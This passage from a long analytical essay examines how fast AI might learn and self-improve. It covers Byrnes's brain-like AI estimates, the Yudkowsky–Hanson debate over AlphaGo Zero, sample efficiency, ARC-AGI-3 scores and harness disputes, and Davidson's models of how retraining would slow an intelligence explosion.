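He assumed that faster chips, parallel experience and the removal of human inefficiencies would let an AI learn at least 100 times faster than a human. At 100 times human speed, 30 years of experience would still take 110 days. Finishing in two weeks would require a speed-up of nearly 800 times, or an AI that needed less than four years of experience at 100 times human speed.

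Byrnes had also lowered his estimate of the computing power required. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he concluded that a single gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. One reader objected that such cards reach their advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, whereas brain activity is sparse, with most connections idle at any moment.

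Byrnes guessed in 2025 that training a brain-like AI from scratch would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, or less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and he expected researchers to use something like ten H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ usable FLOP per second per chip, ten H100s would perform 2 × 10²² FLOP in 58 days, and about 40 would do it in two weeks. A two-week training run would be easily affordable if his guess about compute is right, but no one has an algorithm to test it on.

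He also expected that it would take very little research to get from the first impressive brain-like AI to a superintelligence, meaning an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He estimated zero to 30 person-years, compared with millions in the forecast *AI 2027*. His main reason was that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple, since its design has to fit into the human genome along with everything else. Such an AI would also reach human level without copying human text, so he saw nothing to stop it there.

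Byrnes expected this last stretch to take at most two calendar years, and he couldn't rule out that a single training run would cover all of it, perhaps within one week. Longer runs would limit how much developers could try along the way, since two years fit 52 consecutive two-week runs but only six 110-day runs. The finished system wouldn't know everything, but it could get months or years of subjective study out of a day spent reading about an unfamiliar subject such as cryptocurrency.

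Critics replied that a weaker version of the new algorithm would come first. One pointed out that the core of today's language models is simple enough to explain in 30 pages, but getting from there to the present models still took years of research. He expected early brain-like systems to need perhaps a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime, so companies would train them on huge clusters and put them to work, possibly in combination with language models. He expected such a system to be doing much of the work of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A thousand human lifetimes of computation is 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 290 days even on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example.

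The same critic doubted that an AI would pass quickly from human level to far beyond it. Byrnes had compared his brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to become far stronger. The critic estimated that becoming strongly superhuman at Go probably takes 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching a skilled human's level. We can't tell from Go whether the same is true of general ability. If it is, an AI that reached a skilled human's level in two weeks would need at least another year on the same chips to become strongly superhuman.

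Another critic argued that evolution could have built the brain's algorithm only through a series of steps that were each useful, perhaps twenty of them, so an AI with only some of those steps would already be useful. A third participant pointed out that engineers who copy a steam engine part by part may have nothing that works until they add the last part. Byrnes thought incomplete versions would do nothing that language models couldn't already do better, so few people would pay attention to them until the algorithm was nearly finished.

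## Does mastering one domain show how fast a system can learn in general?

Nobody has a general AI whose learning they can time, so forecasters have used learning speeds from systems that do one thing. Byrnes based his 140-day estimate on a StarCraft program, and people who expect a very fast intelligence explosion have often cited AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go and became superhuman within days. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed in public about how much we can infer from a result like that.

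### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", a sudden jump in ability by a single AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky thought it could take weeks or hours. Hanson expected many companies to improve AI together, and he put great weight on what he called content, the knowledge and habits that people have accumulated. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes one of his examples. Hanson thought that if a group of people with a better brain design were left alone in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have a civilisation to draw on.

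In the October 2017 post published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero counted against this view. Go players had spent centuries working out openings and tactics and teaching them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge and played better than the version that did. It also had a simpler design, with one neural network where the original AlphaGo had two, so DeepMind hadn't needed a market of specialised suppliers to build it. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far better than any human, without any AI improving itself. If a program could do without centuries of human knowledge in Go, Yudkowsky saw little reason to expect the need for such knowledge to hold AI back in other domains.

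He also mentioned that AlphaGo Zero used only four TPUs, but those were probably the chips it used to play matches, so the figure understates the computing power needed for training. If AlphaGo Zero chose its training moves as quickly as AlphaZero did, games lasted roughly 200 moves, and each machine played one game at a time, three days of self-play would have needed about 760 machines.

Yudkowsky later added to the post, conceding that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI and that people do something that makes them much more general. But if even general AI had to progress slowly, one field at a time and with help from a large market, he would not have expected a program without that generality to progress as AlphaGo did. He had also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, while the wider world is full of facts that people took centuries to gather and that fast thinking can't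 replace. He answered that people learn these facts from one another within a lifetime, so anyone making this objection would have to explain why an AI couldn't learn them quickly too.

Hanson replied that he had never doubted that an economy with AI could grow faster than today's. The disagreement was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He counted AlphaGo Zero as one more and expected others to follow. But in his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He therefore saw one more good tool as little evidence that a few simple tools would be enough. He thought the best evidence would come from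 seeing how complicated broadly capable systems are, and the human brain was arguably the only one available.

One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had removed complexity. Earlier programs contained a lot of detail about the game that the new design made unnecessary. Hanson answered that he was treating the result as the difference between having N simple tools and having N + 1. A comment defending his position used terrorism as an analogy. A large attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every quiet day is a little evidence that they aren't, and the whole record may show no change.

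In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says his view would shift further if he saw large single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance, and in particular evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky was right that inherited knowledge is a weak barrier in a field where a program can generate all the experience it needs, and AlphaZero confirmed this within two months by learning chess and shogi as well. Hanson was asking how many fields are like that, which no result in Go could settle. Go also had little commercial competition, so one well-funded laboratory could get far ahead of everyone else. We should expect smaller jumps in an industry where rich companies are already competing.

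*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts AlphaGo Zero partly in Yudkowsky's favor but considers language models, which learn from a large share of everything people have written, at least as important. The review also says that the StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs needed human data to get started. That is true of AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, but not of OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, which learned by playing against itself, although people designed its rewards.

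### What makes Go easy to learn

Readers of the MIRI post listed properties of Go that suit this kind of training. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Both players see the whole board, and nothing is left to chance. The number of legal moves is large but finite, and the program can consider all of them at least one move ahead. The game ends with a definite winner. Few jobs have even most of these properties. A lawyer preparing a case doesn't know what the other side knows, can't replay the trial a million times, and may never find out which argument made the difference.

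Another reader pointed out that in Go, everything a player needs is on the board, but most of what a person knows comes from other people. Somebody who has never been to China can't work out facts about it by thinking hard, and a general AI couldn't learn them through self-play either.

The objection to using Go as a measure of learning speed is that the program had unlimited, perfectly marked practice, which most fields don't offer. The AI researcher François Chollet generalized this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone is a poor measure of this because a developer can raise it as far as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Two students with the same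 exam mark haven't shown the same ability to learn if one studied for a week and the other for ten years.

Measured by games played, AlphaGo Zero looks less efficient than a single human player but more efficient than humanity as a whole. One reader guessed that a serious player plays two games a day for 60 years, or about 44,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 110 times as many. But if 120 million people had each played that much throughout history, humanity would have needed about five trillion games to reach its present standard, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero. Other readers doubted that counting games makes sense for people, who improve mainly by solving set problems and going over games together. Ten quick games may teach a person no more than one slow one.

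Atari games from the 1980s allow a cleaner comparison with an individual human. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2017) compared a DeepMind program with a professional games tester. The program had about 924 hours of play on each game and the tester had about two, so the program needed more than 450 times as much practice. That gap closed sooner than many people expected. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero got two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, and its median score was slightly higher than the human one. Its mean and median scores were also nearly three times the previous best for that amount of play. The tester still had an advantage, because he had grown up among objects that move, fall and collide, while EfficientZero had to learn from scratch what was on the screen.

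### Does inefficiency make learning slow?

A learner that needs 450 times as much practice as another, but practices 450 times as fast, finishes at the same time. Poor sample efficiency therefore delays learning only where practice is slow, expensive or scarce. AlphaGo Zero's inefficiency meant that DeepMind used more electricity and chips, but it added very little time. In a field where each attempt takes a month, the same inefficiency would make training impractically slow.

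Driving is one such field. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while the self-driving company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more to train its cars. It also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's study of self-driving cars, which took decades to build because developers could not let them crash as freely as AlphaZero lost games. Simulators help, but somebody still has to check the results on real roads.

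Inefficient learning also takes extra time when the task keeps changing. AlphaStar stopped learning once it started playing the public. Each region has only about 200 Grandmasters, and some of the best players have suggested that its results levelled off because they played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. That evidence is anecdotal, but having a skill at one moment is different from being able to keep it.

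One forecaster used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much computation a slow-learning general AI might need. At a little over half an hour a game, AlphaGo Zero's training games come to about 300 years of human play, so an equally inefficient general AI might need as much computation as running a brain for 300 years. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, this is about 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what was used to train GPT-4. The same three-day run has thus been used as evidence both that AI learns quickly and that it learns slowly. Both arguments assume that Go is typical of other domains, and its properties listed above give good reason to doubt that.

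### A thousand fields at three days each

Suppose Go is typical, so that a system needs three days to master any field, and that a broadly competent AI has to master 1,000 fields. Learning them one after another would take 3,000 days, or 8.2 years. This arithmetic underlies a common version of the objection, that mastering one narrow field in three days is no reason to expect general competence soon.

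But 1,000 sets of hardware could learn the 1,000 fields side by side in three days. The number of fields adds to the cost, and to the calendar time only if the developer can't afford to run them in parallel. The total also falls if the fields have something in common. If a fraction f of each three-day run teaches things that every field needs, a single machine can learn that part once:

**days in sequence = 3f + 1,000 × 3 × (1 − f)**

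| Share that all fields have in common | One set of hardware | 1,000 sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 years | 3 days |
| Half | 4.1 years | 3 days |
| 90% | 10 months | 3 days |
| 99% | 33 days | 3 days |

The last column stays at three days because one machine first learns the common part and the others then learn the rest in parallel. If the fields had to be learned in a particular order, the time would depend on the longest chain of prerequisites, as it does with Byrnes's lessons.

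The weak part is the assumption that every field takes three days. If 999 fields took three days and the last one, say nursing, took two years because the practice involved real patients, the whole set would take two years, no matter how many easy fields were added. The objection from narrowness is therefore strongest when it explains why a particular field takes a long time to learn. Pointing out that there are many fields is a weak objection.

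A thousand specialist programs would also not add up to one general system. In the discussion of Hanson's reply, one reader said that an AI could switch programs according to the task, as anyone with a computer does, and others mentioned IBM's Watson, which chose among several methods to answer quiz questions. Switching can't help with a task that none of the programs covers. It also works badly for tasks that draw on several fields, where one program would have to interpret another's results. An intelligence explosion may not require complete breadth, though. A set of specialist programs that covered AI research could start the loop, so it matters how many skills AI research requires.

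### What language models add

Language models learned many fields in a single run, a possibility neither side had described in 2017. Llama 3.1's 89 days of training covered programming, history, medicine and dozens of languages, though not all of them to an expert standard. If we count this as 1,000 fields, training took an average of about two hours per field.

A few years after the AlphaGo Zero post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented that much of it applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard design with a lot of compute was beating more specialised systems without being tuned for the task. Yudkowsky has since claimed this as a success. He says he had argued that one mechanism must serve many fields, because people have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, and that GPT-3 then generalised even further than he had expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search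 of the debate's text didn't find the car-design example, but did find Yudkowsky's claim that an AI could hardly match people at a job like biology research without a whole mind that could learn many other jobs.

On that view, how much mastering one domain shows about general learning ability depends on the domain. Success at chess shows very little, because a specialised program can manage it. Success at biology research would show much more, since the work seems to require forming new hypotheses, planning and handling abstractions. Nobody knows in advance which domains require general intelligence, and people once thought that chess did.

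Language models also support Hanson on an important point. Their breadth comes from text that people took centuries to write. Their short training times show how long it takes to absorb existing knowledge, but are little guide to how long it would take to gather knowledge that nobody has recorded. Hanson's other prediction, that powerful systems would be complicated combinations of parts, did less well, since the central design of these models is mostly one large network. As an example of how well learned material transfers, the review describes how developers now routinely reuse what a network learned from one set of images or text for other tasks.

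### Does training on mathematics and code carry over?

Since late 2024, much of the progress in language models has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. These tasks are quick to practise. Zhou and colleagues found that practice on small machine-learning tasks helped with full-size ones, but that was transfer within one field. It is less clear whether such skill carries over to other fields.

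The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has argued that skill in one domain carries over poorly to others. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models that reason step by step can automate work in a field if they have already learned enough about it and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is right. The foundation infers that a model's ability to reason depends on what it knows about the subject. It finds this strange, because people who can reason can usually do so about unfamiliar subjects too. It concludes that AI will take over new fields one at a time, as companies pay for the data and the checking software.

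The foundation's own puzzles also provide evidence that some ability carries over between domains. In its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Models with pretraining alone did badly for years and still do. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, were the first language models to make real progress, although no one had designed them for coloured grids.

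Some of the later progress may have come from practice on such puzzles rather than from general reasoning. While testing Google's Gemini 3, the foundation noticed that the model referred to the numbers in a puzzle by the colours that ARC uses for them, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. A company could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. A high score would then be closer to AlphaGo Zero's mastery of Go through extensive practice than to the quick learning that Chollet wanted to measure.

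In Transformer's report, Tom Davidson repeats Forethought's argument that only the learning algorithm has to carry over from one field to another. He suggests that an AI that quickly learned to practise law, play Pokémon and predict which drugs would work would probably have found a method good enough for most other fields, and that a small sample of human work might be enough to confirm this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead expects developers to need enormous amounts of recorded expert work in every field.

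Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the doubt to AI research. He divides it into many skills, including designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, running huge computing clusters and making chips. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt at using them would fail, and such delays would stretch the process over several more years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts already limits the work, for example in security testing, where there are a limited number of top specialists to hire.

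These are opinions, and none comes from an experiment that trained a model on mathematics and measured how much faster it then learned nursing. Both sides could be partly right. Companies can record experts in many fields at once, so even Patel's requirement wouldn't mean waiting for one field after another. Reed's delay is harder to avoid because, in his account, each round of recording depends on what went wrong in the previous one.

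### A test with unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, measures learning more directly than any of the examples above. A system has to play a small video game it has never seen, without being given the rules, the controls or the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had expressed the hope that the benchmark would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

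The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or select a cell, though not every game offers all of these. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later ones combine several ideas. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and relied only on notions that nearly everyone has, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things act on purpose. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program that could play both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

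*Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for their own tests, and 55 private games for the competition. People can solve all of them, usually within a few minutes.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for one completed level:

**level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h ÷ a)²**

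Here a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human standard, which is slightly worse than the median for people who finished the level. If h is 20 actions, the scores are as follows.

| Actions the system takes | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 20 | 100% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 200 | 1% |

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so extra speed on early levels doesn't make up for failing later ones. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so a system that finished only the first three at human efficiency would score 6/21, or 29%. A system that finished all six but took ten times as many actions as people would score 1%.

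ARC-AGI-3 scores only the actions a system takes in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can therefore think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The foundation considered counting time, computing power and risk separately, but chose actions as a single measure that works for both people and machines. The benchmark therefore measures sample efficiency within a game, and a system could get a perfect score while taking far longer than a person.

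### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

In March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. Finishing only the introductory level of a six-level game at human efficiency is worth 4.8%, so the models were barely learning anything from the games. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two September scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, both on the semi-private games.

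The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. With the Standard harness, the model can write notes to itself and keep them throughout the game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, condensing it when it gets too long. The model did better with the Provider Adapter harness, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

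The harness had already caused an argument in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI said in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it had been puzzled by the score, because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. With OpenAI's own settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair.

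The Standard harness is the better guide for comparisons over time, and the rise from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra is a very large gain. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including one of its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes results from the two harnesses. It also found that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at full effort with the Standard harness. On games solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting, runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

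Astra's parameters don't change while it plays, so everything it learns about a game has to be in its notes or its record of reasoning. A better memory let the same model learn much faster with no further training. ARC Prize reports that Astra described the rules of each game in compact logical form and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" and also praised how efficiently the model learns.

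This weakens the claim that AI systems can learn only with vast amounts of practice. After general training, a model can learn at least some small, unfamiliar tasks in fewer attempts than a person. Estimates that assume a separate three-day or three-month training run for every new field are too pessimistic for such tasks.

ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is a general AI. It defines general AI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does, and its own games cover a narrow range of skills. The games have exact rules, respond at once and never change, which are several of the properties that made Go easy. They also take minutes, whereas learning to be a surgeon or an engineer takes years, with later lessons building on earlier ones. A condensed record of the model's reasoning might not be adequate over that length of time, and ARC-AGI-3 does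 not test whether it would be.

The score also doesn't count the training that made Astra a good learner, which took place before the first game. If that training included many similar small puzzle games, as the foundation suspects happened with its earlier puzzles, Astra may have had a lot of practice at learning this type of game. The semi-private games are still new to it, so it would have learned something more general than AlphaGo Zero did, but we couldn't assume that it would learn an unfamiliar laboratory technique equally fast.

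## How much would retraining slow AI that improves AI?

If developers have to train every better AI system from scratch, a training run delays each generation of an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson estimated the total delay in a rough research note for Forethought in March 2025. He concluded that retraining would slow an explosion but not stop it. One of his two methods implies that the explosion would take about 20% longer, and the other implies that it would take about three times as long.

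Both methods describe a software intelligence explosion in which AI has taken over all the work of AI research.

### One doubling spent on speed

Davidson counts progress in doublings of software. An improvement doubles software if it is worth as much to AI research as running twice as many copies of the AI. Better AI researchers find the next improvement sooner, but improvements get harder to find. N is the number of times software has to double before the pace of progress doubles, so a lower N means faster acceleration. If software doubles every month at first and N is 5, then after five doublings it doubles every half month. Davidson's rough estimate is 5, though he thinks N could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

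Retraining turns N into N + 1, for the following reasons.

1. Without retraining, a round of the loop consists only of finding better software. After N doublings, the AI researchers do this in half the time.
2. With retraining, each round also includes a training run. The round takes half as long only if the research and the run both do.
3. The N doublings halve the research time, but the run is as long as before, because the developer has used the gains to train more capable models.
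4. One more doubling lets the developer train an equally capable model with half the computation, which takes the same chips half the time.

To turn this into a delay, let S be the level of software, starting at 1, and let g be its growth rate at the start. The growth rate doubles each time S doubles N times, so it equals g × S^(1/N), and

**dS/dt = g × S^(1 + 1/N)**

The time to reach a given level of software is the integral of 1 ÷ (g × S^(1 + 1/N)) up to that level. As the level goes to infinity, the time approaches a finite limit of **N ÷ g**. Replacing N with N + 1 raises this limit to (N + 1) ÷ g, an increase of a fraction 1/N. The table assumes that software starts at a pace of one doubling a month.

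| N | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 50% |
| 5 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 20% |
| 10 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 10% |

Retraining adds the same 1.4 months in every row, so it lengthens a very fast explosion by a much larger proportion than a gradual one. The date when modeled software becomes infinitely good is a convenient way to compare two curves, but real progress would reach some limit first.

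In an example from Eth and Davidson, training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The developer could then cut the run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they also think it possible that software could not keep improving fast enough while each run got shorter than the last.

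Training runs would have to get very short. With N = 5, a 90-day run falls to 45 days after software has doubled in quality six times, and to 17 hours after 42 doublings, when software is about four trillion times as good as at the start. Davidson assumes developers can divide training among their chips well enough to allow this, and warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't.

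He also assumes that research and training happen one after the other. In practice, researchers keep working while a model trains, so some of the training time would overlap with research that had to happen anyway. When he wrote, one to two years passed between major models, far longer than a training run.

### Where the estimate of five comes from

The value of N depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Davidson measures this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If R is that total, software grows as R^r.

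When AI does all the research, R grows at a rate proportional to S. The growth rate of software is r times the growth rate of R, so it is proportional to S ÷ R. Since R is S^(1/r), this is S^(1 − 1/r). For the pace to double, software has to double 1 ÷ (1 − 1/r) times, which gives

**N = r ÷ (r − 1)**

If r is 2, then N is also 2. If r is 1 or less, progress never accelerates.

This formula is too optimistic if doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace of progress. Researchers duplicate one another's work and share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore uses a second number, p, for how many times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Its middle estimate of p is 0.3, and N becomes r ÷ (p × (r − 1)).

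| r | N if p = 1 | N if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 3.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

Davidson and Houlden get their figure of about 5 from r = 2.5 and p = 0.3. They chose 2.5 as a typical value for the cases in which progress accelerates at all. Their median for r over all cases is only 1.2, which gives an N of 20 and a retraining delay of 5%. The lowest N that their ranges allow is 2.3, so by the N + 1 rule retraining would never add more than about 43% to the length of an explosion. Retraining would double the length if N were 1, but N is above 1 even with p = 1, because r ÷ (r − 1) is always above 1.

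Their figures suggest that N + 1 is slightly too low. They estimate that training efficiency doubles every six months, but that software, measured by how many extra researchers it is worth, doubles every three. Software doubles faster because more efficient training also gives access to smarter models, which are worth more than extra copies of the old one. Halving the length of a training run without changing the model's ability uses up one doubling of training efficiency, which by their estimates is worth two doublings of software. N = 5 would then become 7, and acceleration would take 40% longer.

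Davidson and Houlden tested the N + 1 rule in a simulation that starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They drew the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges. The chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. For ten years' worth, the chances were 19% and 17%.

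Retraining seems to help very slightly in these results, which is odd because it causes delay. The differences may be random, or they may arise because the simulation applies the rule in reverse when progress is slowing. The developer can then let its training runs get longer and put the savings into better models, so progress slows less sharply. The simulation also includes the current length of training runs in its starting speed, so it tests only how retraining changes the acceleration afterwards.

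All of this depends on r, which researchers have measured only roughly. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and an estimate of 0.8 for computer chess. The image recognition estimate measures research by the number of researchers in the field, over years when computing power was growing quickly, so it may attribute to researchers progress that depended on better computers. Eth and Davidson lowered their own estimate to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

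*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but very uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments. Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If they are right, the explosion would end before retraining had much effect on its acceleration, though waiting for even one training run could still take up a large part of its duration.

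### The spreadsheet model

For his other estimate, Davidson built a spreadsheet that simulates an intelligence explosion day by day. The simulation starts just after a developer has trained a general AI, using 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days. From then on, the developer uses half of its chips for research and half to continue training the AI.

As algorithms improve, each FLOP of training achieves more. Davidson therefore counts effective FLOP, so one FLOP used with an algorithm four times as efficient counts as four. The AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to its total effective FLOP. As training continues, better algorithms therefore make the AI a better researcher, and it then finds better algorithms.

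Two equations reproduce the figures he published. In them, R is total research, E is total effective training, and t is time in days. R and E both start at 1.

**dR/dt = E ÷ 60**

**dE/dt = R^r ÷ 200**

The 60 is the number of days total research would take to double if the AI never improved. The 200 is the number of days half of the chips would need to repeat the original 100-day run. Algorithmic efficiency is R^r. With r = 1.5, effective training reaches 1.6 times its starting level after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200, as in Davidson's table. His text instead gives a hundredfold increase after 200 days, which fits r = 2.

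Training has little effect at first because it adds to 100 days of work already done. After 60 days, the algorithms are three or four times as efficient, but the AI is only about 60% more productive. In the version without retraining, each improvement in the algorithms makes the AI more productive immediately, so the same discoveries would have made it three or four times as productive.

The next table shows how many months the spreadsheet takes to reach infinity. Davidson also tried a version in which the original training run took only 30 days.

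| N | r | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion three to three and a half times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it takes 30 days. Davidson concluded that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have become shorter before it starts or developers make large gains without retraining.

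His two tables label the first column differently. In one, it is the number of software doublings needed to double the pace, and in the other, it is the number of software doublings for each doubling of total research, which is r. Only the first label can be right, because a higher r means faster progress, yet in both tables the highest number, 4.3, goes with the slowest explosion. Applying the formula N = r ÷ (r − 1) to the four values also gives 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3, which look like the round numbers someone would choose for r.

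### Why the delays differ so much

The N + 1 rule and the spreadsheet give different lengths for a training run at the start of the explosion. Under the rule, a run's length halves each time the pace of progress doubles. The spreadsheet starts with software doubling about once a month, which Davidson describes as roughly ten times the pace of 2025. By then, a developer following the rule would have cut a 100-day run to ten days, but in the spreadsheet the run still takes 100 days.

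If we shorten the first run to ten days by replacing 200 with 20 in the equations above, the explosion takes about 160 days when r is 1.5, compared with 120 without retraining. Retraining therefore makes it a third longer, as the rule predicts when N rises from 3 to 4. The close match is partly luck, because a model with such a short first run also gains a lot just from training for longer. But the result confirms Davidson's explanation that most of the threefold delay comes from the long first run.

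The better estimate therefore depends on how suddenly AI takes over research. If one new model automates all of it at once, the developer will have planned that model's training for slower progress, and the threefold delay is more realistic. If AI takes over gradually, developers will have time to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, and the 20% estimate is closer.

Developers would have a strong reason to shorten their training runs as algorithmic progress sped up. By the calculation in *The longest training run*, the best length for a run is 1 ÷ g, where g is now the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The best length is 8.7 months when efficiency doubles every six months and 43 days when it doubles every month. Each time the pace doubles, the best length halves, exactly as the N + 1 rule requires. If efficiency were doubling every month, a 100-day run would give a developer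 only about 62% as much effective training by a given deadline as a 43-day run.

This calculation estimates how short developers would want training runs to be, but it doesn't show that runs can become that short. It also leaves out the time needed to test each model before using it.

### Training each model from scratch

The spreadsheet is less strict than its description suggests, because the AI keeps everything it has learned and any new algorithm takes effect at once in the training that follows. A developer who trained from scratch would throw the old training away and normally have to commit to one algorithm at the start of the run. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil made a version of the model with retraining from scratch, but doesn't give its results.

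If algorithms improve at a constant rate, g, then by time t, continuous training with the latest algorithm has accumulated e^(gt) ÷ g in effective training, ignoring the small contribution from the early days. The best run from scratch starts 1 ÷ g before time t and uses the algorithm available at its start, which is less efficient than the one at time t by a factor of e. It accumulates e^(gt − 1) ÷ g, or about 37% as much as continuous training.

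A developer that starts from scratch therefore has nearly two-thirds less effective training at any given moment, but its effective training grows just as fast. At a steady one doubling a month, the model trained from scratch would be about 43 days behind. In an explosion, a less capable model would also do less research, so the loss would build up over time. Erdil's stricter assumption should therefore make the delay longer than in Davidson's table, but this calculation can't show by how much because it assumes a constant rate of improvement.

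Even training from scratch would not remove the infinity in these equations if the runs could become as short as the developer liked.

### Why infinity needs vanishing delays

Davidson's equations treat progress as smooth, so that every small gain immediately helps to produce the next one. In reality, a new model can't help design its successor until its own training ends. In an August 2026 paper for Forethought, Toby Ord found that the date when progress becomes infinite in the equations depends on this simplification.

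Smooth equations that grow faster than any exponential usually reach infinity in a finite time. The equation dA/dt = A^1.001, where A is ability, is one example. But under dA/dt = A × log A, ability also grows faster than any exponential, yet it stays finite at every date. Such exceptions are rare in smooth models, but Ord shows that this kind of growth becomes the normal case when improvement happens in whole generations.

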